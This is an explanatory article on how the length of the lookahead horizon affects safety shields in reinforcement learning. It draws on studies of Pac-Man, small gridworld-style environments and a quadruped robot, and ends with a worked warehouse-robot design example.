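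### A logic program that grows with the horizon

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) measured how much computation lookahead takes in a shield written as logical rules with probabilities. One rule might be that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The shield combines the rules with noisy sensor readings to calculate how safe each action is, then makes the safer actions more likely. A compiler turns the rules into a circuit, a fixed network of arithmetic operations, which the shield evaluates during play.

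In a version of Pac-Man, a longer horizon requires sensors for more squares around the agent:

| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

The second step of lookahead reduced violations by 21% and the third by another 12%, but each made evaluation about eight times slower. The fourth step made it a further 41 times slower. Returns and violations are normalised.

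Yang and colleagues do not report returns or violations for the four-step shield. Their agents trained for 600,000 steps. With one shield evaluation per training step, run sequentially, the evaluations would have taken 190 days for the four-step shield and less than five days for the three-step shield.

### What a longer horizon buys

Without a terminal safe set, a longer horizon lets the shield detect more dead ends before the agent enters them. The benefit can come all at once, as on the conveyor belt, where the shield prevents the accident only if it looks at least six steps ahead.

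With a terminal safe set, a longer horizon reduces needless interventions. For example, the car facing the wall has a top speed of *H* − 1, so a longer horizon lets it go faster. A larger terminal set has the same effect. If the set also contains every state in which the car has a speed of 1 or 2 and room to stop, the top speed rises to *H* + 1. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which planning during operation replaces work the designer would otherwise do in advance.

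A longer horizon can also help a planner find a more rewarding recovery. Banerjee and colleagues compared planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps in the task with two thick gates. One step was not enough, and the agent with nine steps improved faster than the one with five, though those two eventually performed equally well. The planner had a fixed limit of about 1,000 simulated states, less than 1% of a full tree with ten options per step and a depth of five, so it explored only the most promising branches.

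If the shield uses a learned model, a longer horizon also adds prediction errors. Suppose each simulated step has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting a violation. In a safe situation, a 10-step rollout then gives a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a 50-step rollout about 39% of the time. The model can also fail to predict a real violation.

### Ten horizons for a shield that learns its model

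In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps. Their shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates by counting the transitions that occur during training. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates these estimates and recalculates the risks.

The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe until the end of the horizon with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. In 5% of training steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks a random action, so that a restrictive shield early in training can't stop it from exploring.

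Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- The MAP estimator gives a single value, which starts at equal probabilities for all outcomes and moves towards the observed frequencies.
- The PAC estimator gives intervals that all contain the true probabilities with high confidence.
- The LUI estimator starts from an assumed interval and adjusts it as data come in, without a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

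With intervals, a robust shield assumes the worst probabilities they allow and an optimistic shield assumes the best. The comparison of horizons used LUI with a robust shield, in five small environments:

- Aircraft: a plane has to keep its vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
- Antlion: an ant has to get past a predator and may slip towards it.
- Sinkholes: the agent crosses slippery ground to reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.
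- Crossroads: the agent picks a safe road or a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps.
- Gravity: the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early.

The table gives the final policy's probability of an unsafe episode, followed by its reward, for eight of the ten horizons. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

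| Horizon | Gravity | Crossroads | Antlion | Sinkholes | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1%; 24.61 | 40.1%; 9.57 | 3.1%; 6.42 | 3.3%; 48.50 | 8.2%; 14.50 |
| 12 | 33.3%; 23.16 | 40.1%; 9.57 | 3.8%; 5.90 | 3.4%; 54.81 | 8.2%; 14.78 |
| 25 | 21.5%; 22.16 | 40.1%; 9.57 | 4.2%; 5.71 | 3.7%; 56.31 | 8.3%; 14.89 |
| 50 | 13.2%; 19.36 | 40.1%; 9.57 | 4.9%; 4.67 | 3.4%; 57.12 | 8.3%; 14.89 |
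| 75 | 6.9%; 13.55 | 40.1%; 9.57 | 4.4%; 4.39 | 3.7%; 56.35 | 8.3%; 14.89 |
| 100 | 4.0%; 8.27 | 0.0%; 5.12 | 4.4%; 5.27 | 3.7%; 57.05 | 8.3%; 14.89 |
| 150 | 2.5%; 3.81 | 0.0%; 5.12 | 3.6%; 5.14 | 3.9%; 57.07 | 8.3%; 14.89 |
| 200 | 1.5%; 1.24 | 0.0%; 5.12 | 3.1%; 5.33 | 3.6%; 57.18 | 8.3%; 14.89 |

A longer horizon made the agent clearly safer in only two of the five environments. Episodes in the aircraft environment end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that changes nothing. The risk there stayed above 5% because the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. The antlion environment showed no consistent trend. In the sinkholes environment, the reward rose up to about 50 steps while safety hardly changed.

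At the crossroads, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road at every horizon up to 75 and blocked it at every horizon from 100 up. The paper describes a risk at each step of that road. If that risk were constant, about 32% of trips would go wrong within the first 75 steps, and the shield would have blocked the road at that horizon. Most of the danger must therefore lie near the end of the road, as in a probabilistic version of the conveyor belt.

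In the gravity environment, safety improved gradually but the reward almost disappeared. With a shield given the true probabilities, the agent received a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield and a horizon of 100, the agent was about as safe but received less than half the reward, so much of the loss probably came from uncertainty about the probabilities. A robust shield assumes the worst case at every step, so its errors accumulate. Overestimating the risk by only 0.05 percentage points per step adds up to 5 percentage points over 100 steps, which is the whole allowance.

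A longer horizon therefore needs more data. Suppose an action either works or causes a crash, has never caused one in *m* tries, and has to be repeated at every step. With the settings in the paper, the MAP estimate of the crash probability is

9 / (*m* + 18).

The agent needs about 1,040 tries without a crash before its estimated risk over six steps falls below 5%, and about 17,500 before its estimated risk over 100 steps does. This may help explain why an agent with the MAP estimator hardly left its starting area in the antlion environment.

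The robust PAC shield, which needs more data than LUI, had no unsafe episodes in the gravity environment, but its reward was −2.56. But a robust estimate didn't always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent tended to stay on the first route it had explored well, because less familiar routes looked more dangerous even when they were safer.

### Half a second for a walking robot

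A shield can also learn to predict safety over a chosen horizon without running simulations during operation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a safety critic for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The critic estimates the probability that the robot will avoid failures such as falls for the next *H* time steps.

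During training, every state fewer than *H* steps before a failure gets the label "unsafe". Five separately trained networks predict safety, and the shield gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. It then calculates how a small change in the action would affect predicted safety. If predicted safety is too low or falling too fast, the shield uses a formula to adjust the action as little as it can. The horizon affects only the training labels, so a longer one adds no computation during operation.

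Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground with random variations in its body, sensors and surroundings. They tested it on flat and uneven ground, either with large random errors in its actions or with shoves twice as strong as in training. They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, or 0.02 to 1 second at 50 steps per second, with five training runs for each horizon.

At every horizon, the shielded robots were more robust than an unshielded one. A horizon of 1 was too short, and the robot failed more often under strong disturbances. With a horizon of 50, the shield was sometimes too cautious, which lowered the return and, in some tests, the success rate. A horizon of 25, or half a second, gave the most consistent results and was best or nearly best across a wide range of disturbances, especially for shoves and on uneven ground.

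The longest horizon may have done worse partly because of how it labels states. Suppose a shove makes a fall unavoidable ten steps in advance. With a horizon of 50, the critic also learns to treat about 40 earlier steps of normal walking as unsafe. Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each unsafe state a weight of 0.95^*k*, where *k* is the number of steps until the failure. But the misleading labels would still make up about 57% of the total weight for this fall, compared with 44% for a horizon of 25 and none for a horizon of 10. However, a horizon of 10 would miss mistakes that take longer to cause a fall.

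The result is specific to this robot and simulator, and the critic comes with no proof of safety. The critic was right in only 62% of cases in a test with shoves on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. The paper's list of settings also gives a horizon of 5, which conflicts with the recommended 25.

### Can the horizon change from state to state?

A fast car needs a longer horizon than a slow one, so a fixed horizon wastes computing time whenever the car is slow. Model predictive shielding already avoids most of this waste by ending its simulation as soon as the backup policy reaches the terminal safe set, so *H* is only an upper limit.

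*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) varies the lookahead depth in ordinary planning, where the aim is to maximize reward. Its algorithms choose a depth for each state according to the current estimate of future reward. They worked well in a maze and in Atari games, and the paper proves that they converge with less computation. But the proofs assume that the planner already has a roughly accurate estimate of the achievable reward, and the paper leaves open whether an adaptive horizon can always beat the best fixed one.

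The same method would be risky in a shield without a terminal safe set. If a learned estimate wrongly rates a state as safe, the shield would shorten its lookahead where it needs a long one. A rule based on physics, such as the stopping time at the current speed, doesn't have this weakness.

### Choosing a horizon

A designer can choose a horizon in four steps:

1. Find the longest possible delay between a mistake and the harm it causes, under the worst conditions the agent may meet.
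2. Measure the longest time a check takes on the hardware the agent will use. Include situations in which the shield has to intervene, since these are often the slowest.
3. Choose a design that fits both limits. A full search works if the delay is short, and its horizon must be one step longer than the delay. If the delay is long or has no limit, use a backup policy with a terminal safe set. If no such set is available, a learned critic is the remaining option, without a guarantee.
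4. Decide what the agent does when a check is late, and make sure that this response is itself safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at up to 2 metres per second, slows by 1 metre per second each second when braking, and makes a decision every 50 milliseconds. It needs two seconds, or 40 steps, to stop from top speed, so a full search would need a horizon of 41. With four actions at each step and a million simulated steps per second, one search would take more than 100 billion years.

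A backup rollout of 41 steps takes 0.04 milliseconds. 460 random recoveries take 19 milliseconds, which leaves time for the rest of the robot's software. The robot can move 10 centimetres during a 50-millisecond decision, so the check should start from where the robot will be when its next action begins.

If a check is late, the robot carries out a braking command prepared in advance. This is safe only if the other vehicles can't drive into a stationary robot. Frequent late checks would slow the robot down, and the designer could then simplify the simulation or lower the top speed. At 1 metre per second, the robot stops in 20 steps and needs a horizon of only 21 steps.
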